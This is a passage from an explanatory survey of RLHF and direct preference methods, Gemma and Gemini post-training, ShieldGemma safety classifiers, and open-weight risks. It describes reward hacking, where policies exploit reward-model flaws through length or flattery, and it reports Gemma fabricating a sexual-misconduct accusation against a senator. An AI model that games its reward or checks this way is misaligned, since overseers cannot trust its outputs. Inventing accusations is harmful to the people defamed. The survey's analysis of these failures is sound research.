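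Raters then compared four summaries for each of 100 posts. They chose SLiC-HF's summary 73 percent of the time and the dataset's own summary 13 percent. A model fine-tuned only on the best of its eight samples won 5 percent of the comparisons, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning what to avoid.

The SLiC-HF paper compared its 770-million-parameter policy with PPO using summaries that OpenAI had already published from a 6-billion-parameter model. Raters preferred SLiC-HF 66 percent of the time, but its summaries were longer, averaging 37 words to PPO's 33. Among summaries of similar length, the two methods did about equally well. The base models also differed, so the experiment shows that a method that needs less compute can compete with PPO, but not that SLiC-HF's loss is better.

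### Choosing which pairs to learn from

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues also published in May 2023, became the best-known direct method. It starts from the solution to the RLHF objective with a KL penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

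Rearranging this gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each prompt. The policy's probabilities can therefore replace a reward model's scores, and DPO trains them to predict the raters' choices.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, identified a weakness in the data. To estimate the best policy well, a developer needs comparisons between replies that this policy would write, but the available comparisons usually come from other models. Their method, RSO, approximates the missing replies. It trains a reward model, draws 64 candidates from the supervised model and accepts each with probability

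$$e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. With $\beta = 0.5$, a candidate that matches the highest score is certain to pass, one that scores 0.5 lower passes 37 percent of the time, and one that scores 2 lower passes 2 percent of the time. RSO keeps eight candidates, has the reward model label pairs of them, and trains the policy on those pairs.

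With a very small $\beta$, the algorithm accepts only the top candidates. Many developers choose samples for further fine-tuning this way, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the practice as one of the most widely used and least documented in the field. Selecting only the top candidates relies completely on the reward model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, $\beta = 0.5$ worked better than $\beta = 0$.

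The next table shows how often a PaLM 2 judge preferred the policy's output to the dataset's reference text. All three versions used the DPO loss.

| Source of the training pairs | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons (DPO) | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| The supervised model's samples | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| Samples accepted by RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% |

In dialogue, nearly all of the gain came from using the model's own samples, labeled by a reward model. Rejection sampling added only 1.4 points. Human raters saw a larger difference. They chose RSO's dialogue reply as the best of the three 31 percent of the time, the middle version's 22 percent and DPO's 15 percent. RSO takes more compute than DPO because it requires a reward model and 64 samples per prompt, but all of that work is done before policy training starts.

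### IPO and preferences that look certain

Most pairs in a preference dataset have a single label. If one rater chose reply A over reply B, the data show A winning every time, even if other raters would have disagreed. DPO can take such a label too far. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. DPO's loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta h}}.$$

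With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.47 at $h = 5$ and 0.007 at $h = 50$. It keeps falling as $h$ grows, so training can push the rejected reply's probability towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model becomes ineffective.

Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in October 2023. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds their explanation of why RLHF suffers less: fitting a separate reward model has a restraining effect, which DPO loses. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has a fixed target for $h$:

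$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5. Training multiplies the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one by about 148 and then stops, because the loss penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. IPO needs no reward model and takes about as much compute as DPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

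IPO's fixed target has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that using the same target for every pair strengthens the training signal where two replies are almost equally good and weakens it where one is clearly better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's loss can reach zero while the model still ranks a pair wrongly. For example, if the rejected reply starts out 403 times as probable as the preferred one, multiplying the odds in favor of the preferred reply by 148 still leaves the rejected reply 2.7 times as probable.

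Researchers still use IPO. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one of its safety-training methods on it, partly because IPO can handle circular preferences, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent such preferences.

### Labels from a language model

All of these methods need comparisons, and human comparisons are expensive. Anthropic had used AI judgements in Constitutional AI but had not measured them directly against human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) against reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

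Their labeller was the largest version of PaLM 2. It read a prompt and two replies, wrote out its reasoning and then gave probabilities to the answers "1" and "2". These probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, became the label, which preserved some of the labeller's uncertainty. Language models can favour a reply because of its position, so the team ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

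Human evaluators then judged policies trained on each kind of label:

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the supervised model, summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred to the supervised model, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless replies | 88% | 76% |

The first two differences are within the margin of error. The supervised model gave harmless replies 64 percent of the time, so training on either kind of label made it safer. But evaluators in that test judged only whether the replies were harmless, not whether they were useful. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone.

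In a variant called direct RLAIF, a language model rates each new reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. This removes the need to retrain a reward model as the policy changes. For helpful dialogue, the team used the same model to rate replies as the one it was training, and evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the original 66 percent of the time.

However, the labeller's faults become part of the training goal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, but warns that a biased or overconfident judge can distort what the policy learns. If the judge overrates long replies, AI labelling repeats that mistake across the whole dataset.

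### Reward hacking and WARM

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score by exploiting a reward model's errors instead of writing better replies. The result may be clumsy language, needless length or flattery of the user.

In the RSO experiments, for example, Liu and colleagues trained on RSO's samples with SLiC's loss and with DPO's. According to the reward model used in training, the policy's summaries won 93.4 percent of comparisons with SLiC's loss and 92.4 percent with DPO's. A stronger reward model trained on the same human comparisons also ranked SLiC's loss higher, but the PaLM 2 judge ranked DPO's higher, at 71.9 percent against 69.3. A second reward model may therefore miss the problem if it was trained on the same data.

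*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) attributes reward hacking to two causes: the policy's replies drift away from those the reward model was trained on, and the labels are inconsistent. Tired or confused raters may judge replies by length, bullet points or politeness, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time.

WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, combines several reward models into one:

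1. The team starts each reward model from the same pre-trained network.
2. It trains each on the same preferences, but with a different data order and different settings, such as the learning rate.
3. It averages the corresponding parameters of all the finished models.

The older approach runs every reward model and averages their scores, which multiplies the memory and computation needed. WARM instead averages the models' parameters, producing a single network that takes no more memory or computation to run than one reward model. Averaging parameters would ruin networks trained separately from scratch, but it works here because shared pre-training keeps the models' parameters close together.

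Averaging parameters also has an advantage over averaging scores. In a simplified mathematical model, suppose 90 percent of training runs learn to use a feature such as accuracy, and 20 percent pick up an accidental pattern in mislabelled examples. Averaging the scores gives the two features weights of 0.9 and 0.2. Averaging the parameters squares these to 0.81 and 0.04, because it reduces each feature's weight in two successive layers. The accidental pattern's weight falls from about a fifth of the useful feature's to about a twentieth. When the team deliberately reversed 25 percent of the labels, the averaged network did memorise fewer false labels.

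The same calculation shows that WARM cannot fix biases that most runs share. If most raters favour long replies, nearly every run will learn that preference, and averaging will keep it.

In the summarisation tests, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time. The judge was a large PaLM model that had also labelled the training data, so the figure reflects that model's preferences rather than those of human readers. When a policy was trained with a single reward model, its score from a separate, larger reward model rose and then collapsed. Averaging six models raised the peak and delayed the collapse. Averaging ten delayed it further without raising the peak, so WARM postpones reward hacking but does not prevent it.

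### WARP and the averaging of policies

A KL penalty also limits reward hacking, but it holds back useful changes along with harmful ones. In tests on Gemma 7B by Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, a policy without any penalty drifted to a divergence of 200 within about 1,000 steps, largely through reward hacking. With a weight of 0.1, the reward soon stopped improving. WARP, or weight averaged rewarded policies, tries to gain more reward for a given amount of drift. It averages parameters at three stages:

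1. **During training.** The penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own past parameters instead of the fixed supervised model. This average, called the anchor, moves 1 percent of the way towards the policy at each step, so the restraint loosens gradually.
2. **Between policies.** The team trains two policies on the same prompts in different orders and merges them. Their changes from the starting model point in almost perpendicular directions, so a simple midpoint would lie only 71 percent as far from the start as either policy. WARP follows an arc between them that preserves the distance, which gives higher rewards.
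3. **Back towards the start.** The final model lies 30 percent of the way from the starting model to the merged one. Moving back reduces the divergence proportionally more than the reward.

The resulting model is the starting point for another round. Ramé and colleagues compared the policies with two models from the French company Mistral. Each score below is the average strength of preference, not a win rate, with "slightly better" counted as 0.5, "better" as 1 and "much better" as 1.5.

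| Gemma 7B version | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Released version 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving anchor only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

After three rounds, WARP has a small advantage over Mixtral. It also solved 66.8 percent of school mathematics problems, compared with 55.6 percent for version 1.1. Training two policies in each of the three rounds took 46,000 steps in total, about five times as many as a single run of 9,000, but the finished model needs no more compute to run.

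### How best-of-N changes a model's replies

Best-of-N sampling, which Sparrow used with eight replies, multiplies the compute needed for every answer by N. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), short for best-of-N distillation, moves that computation into training. It works out how often best-of-N would choose each possible reply, then trains a policy to produce replies at those frequencies while generating only one per prompt.

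Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes reply $y$, and let $F(y)$ be the share of its replies that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win, one of the N samples must be $y$ and the other N − 1 must score no higher. Any of the N samples can be the winner, so without ties

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = N\, \pi_0(y)\, F(y)^{N-1}.$$

With N = 4, the original probability changes as follows:

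| Reply's position among the original model's replies | $F$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a quarter | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better than three quarters | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Best | close to 1 | close to 4 |

The divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winning replies. Among the winners, $\ln F$ averages −1/N, so the KL divergence is

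$$\ln N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 4, this is ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9, far below the 200 that the unrestrained policy reached in the WARP experiments. Best-of-N picks only from replies the original model wrote, which limits how far it can drift from that model.

The formula also has the same form as RLHF's optimal policy, with a reward of $\ln F(y)$ and a KL penalty of weight 1/(N − 1). This reward depends only on a reply's rank, so a reply that the reward model greatly overrates gains no more than one that narrowly comes first. Sessa and colleagues suspect that this makes reward hacking harder, though it would not help if the reward model ranked a bad reply first. The reward is −4.6 for a reply at the first percentile, −0.69 for the median and 0 for the best, so it mainly discourages bad replies.

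### Training a policy to match best-of-N

To move the policy towards these frequencies, BOND needs a measure of the distance between the two distributions. The KL divergence gives different results in each direction. The forward version penalises the policy if it would rarely write the winning replies. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the winners and preserves variety, but the policy may also keep many mediocre replies. The backward version penalises the policy's own replies if best-of-N would rarely show them. It works like reinforcement learning and can make the policy repeat a few safe answers.

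BOND minimises a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence:

$$J = (1-w)\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi) + w\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}}).$$

With equal weights, the policy came close to best-of-N by both measures in a summarisation test, and its replies ranked about as highly as those from the backward version alone.

A large N would still require many samples during training. BOND avoids this by repeating a small improvement. A policy that matches best-of-2 can become the new starting point, and the best of two replies from that policy is equivalent to the best of four from the original. Ten such rounds would match best-of-1,024. The starting point therefore follows the policy, like WARP's anchor.

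For Gemma, the team used a more efficient version called J-BOND. For each prompt, the anchor generates two replies and the policy one. The better anchor reply is used as a supervised example. The policy's reply is penalized by $\ln 16$, about 2.77, only if it scores below both anchor replies. A median reply scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is about 0.69, which matches its reward of $\ln 0.5$, about −0.69, in the exact method.

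On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward for the same divergence than standard reinforcement learning with any of four KL weights from 0.001 to 1. It also didn't require choosing a weight in advance. Moving the anchor slightly at every step produced less drift than moving it all at once every 50 steps, with the same reward. These comparisons use the reward model's scores, so they are better evidence that J-BOND optimises efficiently than that people would prefer its replies.

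### From research to released models

BOND has the clearest record of use. Sessa and colleagues report that Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1, the programming model CodeGemma 1.1 and RecurrentGemma, which has a different network design. Google later used improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP for Gemma 3. Google also used AI feedback to train Gemini 2.5, with a model grading replies, though this differs from the experiment by Lee and colleagues. SLiC-HF, RSO and IPO appear to have remained research methods at Google.

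The moving anchor is now used outside chatbots too. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematical reasoning. Compared with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, it raised the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt and the share it solved at least once in several attempts. *EMAgnet* (2026) cites similar benefits in RLHF and in training with one or several agents.

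Best-of-N has also become a common way to create preference data. A developer samples N replies and pairs the best with the worst or with a random one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed that if the rejected reply is an independent sample from the original model, a reward model trained on such pairs learns $(N-1)\ln F(y)$ plus a constant. This is BOND's reward on a larger scale. A larger N makes the difference between good and bad replies clearer but leaves fewer comparisons between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating replies is the main expense.

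## Post-training open models in the Gemma family

Most of what Google has disclosed about using BOND, WARM and WARP in finished models concerns Gemma, its family of smaller models. Google publishes the weights (the network's parameters) of Gemma models but keeps Gemini's private. Anyone can therefore download a Gemma model, run it on their own computer, examine its internal calculations and train it further. The Gemma reports also name training methods that the Gemini reports leave out. Since both families come from the same research, the Gemma reports offer some evidence of how Google trains Gemini, but Gemma models can learn from a larger model, which Google's largest Gemini model cannot do.

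### From Gemma 1 to Gemma 2

Google trained the first Gemma models with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. To choose the fine-tuning data, the team had a larger model compare responses from each candidate model with those from a baseline model, using separate sets of prompts for skills such as creativity and factuality. According to *Gemma*, the team also used such comparisons to limit reward hacking. If reward scores rise but an independent judge finds no improvement, the model may be exploiting flaws in the reward.

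Human raters then compared Gemma 1.1 with Mistral 7B. With ties counted as half a win, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma won 61.2 percent of comparisons on following instructions and 63.5 percent on safety. The 2-billion-parameter model won 45 percent on instructions but 60.1 percent on safety, so safe behaviour seems to depend less on size than general ability does.

In *Gemma 2* (2024), a larger model wrote most of the responses used in supervised fine-tuning. The reward model was about ten times the size of the policy and placed more emphasis on long conversations. A much larger reward model should be harder for the policy to exploit, though the team did not test this separately. They also averaged models from training runs with different settings.

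Raters tested the models in conversations based on 500 scenarios, such as making a plan, with an average of 8.4 user turns per conversation. They gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 a satisfaction score of 3.64 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the older 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. The largest Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 4.20.

### Distillation from a larger teacher

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary pre-training, only the token that actually came next counts as correct. In distillation, the target is the teacher's whole distribution, and training minimises

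$$L = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v),$$

where $v$ runs over every token that could come next, and both models have read the same preceding text.

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Rafael Nadal was born in Manacor". Ordinary training makes "Manacor" more probable and every alternative less probable, including "Spain" and "1986", which would also be true. A teacher model might give "Manacor" 40 percent, "Spain" 30 percent, "1986" 20 percent and "Madrid" almost nothing. The student model learns about several good and bad continuations from a single position.

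Google pre-trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models and every size of Gemma 3 using distillation, in which a model learns from a larger "teacher" model. To measure the benefit, the Gemma 2 team trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens. The version trained the ordinary way averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the one that learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.7.

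Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so training on the teacher's full distribution at every position would take a lot of computing resources. The team sampled 256 tokens per position, favouring those to which the teacher assigned higher probabilities, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. It also found that a smaller teacher works better for short training runs and a larger one for long runs. This may explain why earlier researchers, who often used short runs, had recommended small teachers.

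In post-training, the student can also generate a reply itself and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each token. This trains it to continue from its own mistakes, which imitating finished replies alone does not. The teacher's probabilities also provide a target for each token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for the whole reply. However, the student also learns the teacher's errors.

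### Rewards that a program can check

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training that combines distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher with reinforcement learning based on improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP. The rewards came from three sources:

- **Human feedback**, through averaged reward models.
- **Code execution**, which shows whether a program works.
- **Known answers** to mathematical problems.

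The last two are verifiable rewards. If the final answer to a maths problem is wrong, a policy can't raise its score by writing a more confident or flattering reply, though it may still be rewarded for reaching the right answer by faulty reasoning.

The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 89.0 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 55.6 percent for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose only from 20.4 to 29.7. Accuracy on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, barely rose, from 9.2 to 10.0 percent, while the score on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers keep to a supplied document, rose from 62.4 to 74.9. This pattern is consistent with training that teaches a model how to use information without adding many facts. Pre-training changed too, however, so post-training may not account for all of the gains.

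The reports for all four generations also describe filtering the post-training data. The team removed unsafe responses, duplicates and examples of "mistaken self-identification", which could teach Gemma to call itself by the wrong name. It also added examples of hedging, refusing to guess and relying on a supplied text, and found that these improved factuality without lowering other scores.

### What changed in Gemma 4

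Google released Gemma 4's weights on 2 April 2026 and its technical report three months later, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode that lets the model write out its reasoning before answering. The report does not name a reinforcement learning algorithm, so it is unclear whether Google still used BOND, WARM and WARP.

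The table shows some of Google's results. E2B is the smallest Gemma 4 model.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, competition maths | 20.8% | 37.5% | 89.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 29.1% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (Elo rating) | 110 | 633 | 2150 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 42.4% | 43.4% | 84.3% |
| MMLU Pro, exam questions | 67.6% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
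| IFEval, following checkable instructions | 90.4% | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| IFBench, a harder test of the same skill | 32.0% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Tau2 retail, simulated customer service | 6.6% | 34.6% | 86.4% |

Gemma 4 used its thinking mode in these tests, and Gemma 3 doesn't have one, so the gains reflect both a better model and extra computation for each answer. Thinking can't explain all of the progress, because Google ran its long-document tests without it and the larger model still improved. Its accuracy on RULER, with inputs of 128,000 tokens, rose from 66.0 to 96.4 percent, although changes to the network's design probably contributed.

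Google writes that E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. That fraction counts only E2B's 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, out of about 5 billion in total. But E2B scored 4.1 on GraphWalks, a long-document reasoning test, compared with 32.8 for Gemma 3 27B.

### Safety without control of the model

When Google serves a model from its own computers, it can filter requests and replies and replace a faulty version. It cannot do either for weights that people have downloaded. The first Gemma report acknowledges that a release is irreversible and that Google cannot prevent people from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes.

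Google judged that Gemma 1, 2 and 3 would each have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger or more powerful open models were already available. The argument is reasonable for one release, but every developer can make it about every release, and together those releases can still increase the risk.

Google also tested the generations differently. It tested Gemma 2 for hacking, self-replication and persuasion skills. The 27-billion-parameter version solved 34 of 76 hacking challenges, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google ran fewer tests on Gemma 3, reasoning that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about a weaker one. This reasoning is sensible for the model as released, but someone can later fine-tune open weights to improve a particular skill. For Gemma 4, Google reports major safety improvements in every category and few unjustified refusals,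 but gives no figures.

### ShieldGemma and the choice of a threshold

Google publishes a Responsible Generative AI Toolkit to help developers add their own protections. It contains guidance, definitions of harmful content, and tools such as ShieldGemma, a set of safety classifiers built on Gemma 2. Developers can use ShieldGemma to check users' messages before they reach the chatbot and its replies before they reach users.

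Like Sparrow's rule model, ShieldGemma reads a written rule and a text and answers "Yes" or "No", here to whether the text breaks the rule. A program converts the probabilities of those two tokens into a score. *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the formula

$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha},$$

where $LL$ is a token's log-probability, $T$ adjusts how extreme the scores are, and $\alpha$ pulls them towards 0.5. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the score is 0.67 with $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, and 0.64 with $\alpha = 0.1$.

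Most of the training texts were synthetic. The team had Gemini write requests and replies on sensitive topics, then selected 15,000 examples that were varied and hard to classify. Three people labelled each example, and the team used the majority label. To reduce bias, the team also copied training examples and replaced an identity term, such as a nationality, with another of the same kind, keeping the original label.

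The next table compares F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 1.

| Classifier | Google's prompts | Google's replies | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.825 | 0.743 | 0.812 | 0.704 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.828 | 0.753 | 0.821 | 0.694 |
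| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.830 | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.729 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.782 | – | 0.790 | 0.254 |
| Llama Guard 1 (Meta) | – | – | 0.758 | 0.616 |
| WildGuard | 0.779 | 0.656 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.683 |

The smallest ShieldGemma did almost as well as the largest, which is useful for developers who need a filter that uses little compute. WildGuard beat two of the three ShieldGemma models on ToxicChat, so Google's statement that all three outperform every rival is slightly too strong. The comparison also favours ShieldGemma because its F1 scores use the best threshold for each test, while WildGuard gives only a yes or no, with no threshold to adjust.

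Developers have to choose that threshold themselves. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 are harmful, and a classifier gives these invented results:

| Block replies scoring at least | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 17 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 43 | 7 | 37 |

Lowering the threshold stops 10 more harmful replies but blocks 25 more harmless ones. This trade is worthwhile if missing a harmful reply is more than 2.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. In general, if a miss is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm and the scores are accurate probabilities, the developer should block a reply when its score $p$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$. A counselling service for teenagers might set $c$ at 4 or more, for a threshold of 0.2 or lower, while a crime writer's assistant could use a much higher one. The ShieldGemma team warns that its classifiers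 may be too cautious and advises developers to adjust the threshold for each use.

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) extends the method to images, with a 4-billion-parameter classifier built on Gemma 3. It covers sexual, dangerous and violent images, and its training labels came from a Gemini model instead of people. Google tested it for violence on about 500 images, 32 percent of which broke the policy. The reported precision and recall imply that it missed about 15 violent images and wrongly flagged about 35 harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini missed none but wrongly flagged about 240.

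False alarms matter more when harmful images are rare. If only 1 percent of 10,000 images were violent, the same error rates would produce about 90 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. ShieldGemma 2 also processes one image at a time and isn't designed to detect harm that comes from combining a picture with the words printed on it.

### How further fine-tuning weakens safety

Developers often fine-tune open models for a particular job, and this can weaken safety behaviour even when nobody intends it. Suppose a clinic trains Gemma on 2,000 conversations about booking appointments, in which the assistant always does what the patient asks. The training reinforces compliance and changes parameters that Gemma's refusals also depend on, and nothing in the data would preserve those refusals.

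Kili Technology reports that fine-tuning Gemma weakens its safety training, and more so at higher LoRA ranks. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small correction to them. A higher rank gives the correction more adjustable values, which allows larger changes in behaviour. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million values, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 and a rank-64 correction about 524,000. Kili's summary includes no measurements, and the company sells services for preparing training data, so this is limited evidence for the size of the effect.

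Google made ShieldGemma by fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models as classifiers. Google warns developers not to use it for chat, where it may produce unsafe content because it had no further safety training for conversation.

A developer fine-tuning Gemma can add examples of appropriate refusals to the training data, repeat the safety tests afterwards and run a separate classifier that the fine-tuning does not affect. These measures would not stop a malicious user, who can leave out the classifier. They don't have to remove Gemma's safety training either, because Google DeepMind also publishes the pre-trained weights, which it intended partly for safety research. Safety training in an open model therefore protects mainly against accidents and casual misuse.

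### The withdrawal from AI Studio

Gemma was also available in AI Studio, Google's website where developers can try its models. In a letter to Sundar Pichai, US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote that Gemma, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, had generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign. BusinessGhana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio* quotes her as saying that none of it was true and that the campaign took place in 1998. The links Gemma gave as evidence led to error pages and unrelated articles.

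Whitwam's *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (2025) reports that Google announced Gemma's removal from AI Studio on 31 October 2025, hours after Blackburn published the letter. The company said Gemma was not meant for consumers' factual questions and kept it available to developers through its API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* connects the case to a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over similar false claims.

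Blackburn rejected Google's written reply. In *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), her office reports that Google says such hallucinations are inherent to all language models and that the removal sufficiently reduced the risk. She called the episode a "catastrophic failure of oversight" of a model with more than 200 million downloads.

Google was right that Gemma is a poor source of facts, as the SimpleQA results show. But a model with poor factual recall can still avoid fabricating an accusation by responding that it has no information about one, and Google had included examples of hedging in Gemma's training to encourage this. ShieldGemma might not have caught the answer, since none of its six harm categories specifically covers false claims about a person. Removing Gemma from AI Studio made it harder for casual users to ask it such questions,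 but did not change the copies that people had already downloaded.

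## Training a model to reason before it answers, from Flash Thinking to Deep Think

In December 2024, 16 months before Gemma had a thinking mode, Google launched Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Earlier Gemini models began their answer straight after the question. Jack Rae, the technical lead for this work, called that a bottleneck in a 2025 talk, *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, because the network does a fixed amount of computation before it starts to answer, however hard the question is. A larger network does more computation, but it does so for easy questions too.

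Thinking lets a model do more computation before it answers. Each token of reasoning takes another pass through the network, and later passes can build on the tokens that earlier ones produced. According to *Gemini 2.5*, a thinking model can make tens of thousands of these passes before it responds. Flan-PaLM had learned to reason by imitating worked examples, whereas Gemini's thinking models learned mainly through reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to check the final answer.

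### One training step on a mathematics problem

Suppose the problem is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, but not by both?" The answer is 51. Google has not published its algorithm, but a simple version of reinforcement learning would work like this:

1. The model makes several attempts, each with its own thinking and final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with 51 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It ignores the thinking.
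3. The program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. Training makes every token in the above-average attempts more probable and every token in the below-average ones less probable.

| Attempt | Thinking | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds the 50 multiples of 2 and the 33 multiples of 3 | 83 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | Does the same, then subtracts the 16 multiples of 6 | 67 | 0 | −0.5 |
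| C | Gets 67, tests the method on the numbers 1 to 6, finds it wrong, subtracts 16 again | 51 | 1 | +0.5 |
| D | Counts 34 multiples of 2 only and 17 multiples of 3 only | 51 | 1 | +0.5 |

For $n$ attempts, the parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar{R}) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid x, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $a_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, $R_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar{R}$ is the average. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that raises the token's probability fastest.

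Attempt C contains the same mistake as B, so this step rewards the mistake's tokens along with the rest of C, but B's penalty roughly cancels that reward. The test on the numbers 1 to 6 appears only in C, so its tokens become more probable. Over many problems, habits that often lead to correct answers become more common without anyone labelling them as good.

Rae described this happening at Google. A model in training proposed a formula for a number puzzle, tested it, wrote that it did not hold and tried another approach. The team had not been sure whether such a vague signal would be enough or how much structure to build into the reasoning.

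The problems must also suit the model's ability. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem half the time will get a mix of right and wrong answers in 87.5 percent of groups of four. If it solves the problem 1 percent of the time, only about 4 percent of groups will be mixed.

A reward model trained on raters' preferences becomes less reliable as the policy changes, but the comparison with 51 stays just as accurate throughout training. This probably makes much longer training worthwhile, although a model can cheat on some checks, such as a program's tests.

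### What Google disclosed about Gemini 2.5

*Gemini 2.5* reports that the Gemini Team increased the compute for reinforcement learning and changed the algorithm to keep longer runs stable. The team emphasised both verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, as in Gemma 3's training, and "model-based generative rewards", where a language model generates the feedback. It used the second kind because no program can check qualities such as the warmth of a birthday message.

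The team reports that the reward in its safety training combined scores from an ordinary reward model with scores from a "Critic", the model that graded replies against rubrics. The team can change what the Critic rewards just by rewriting the rubric, but changing the reward model requires new human comparisons.

The model trained partly in environments where it had to use tools over several steps. The team also collected a varied set of software engineering tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 59.6 percent of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 22.3 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

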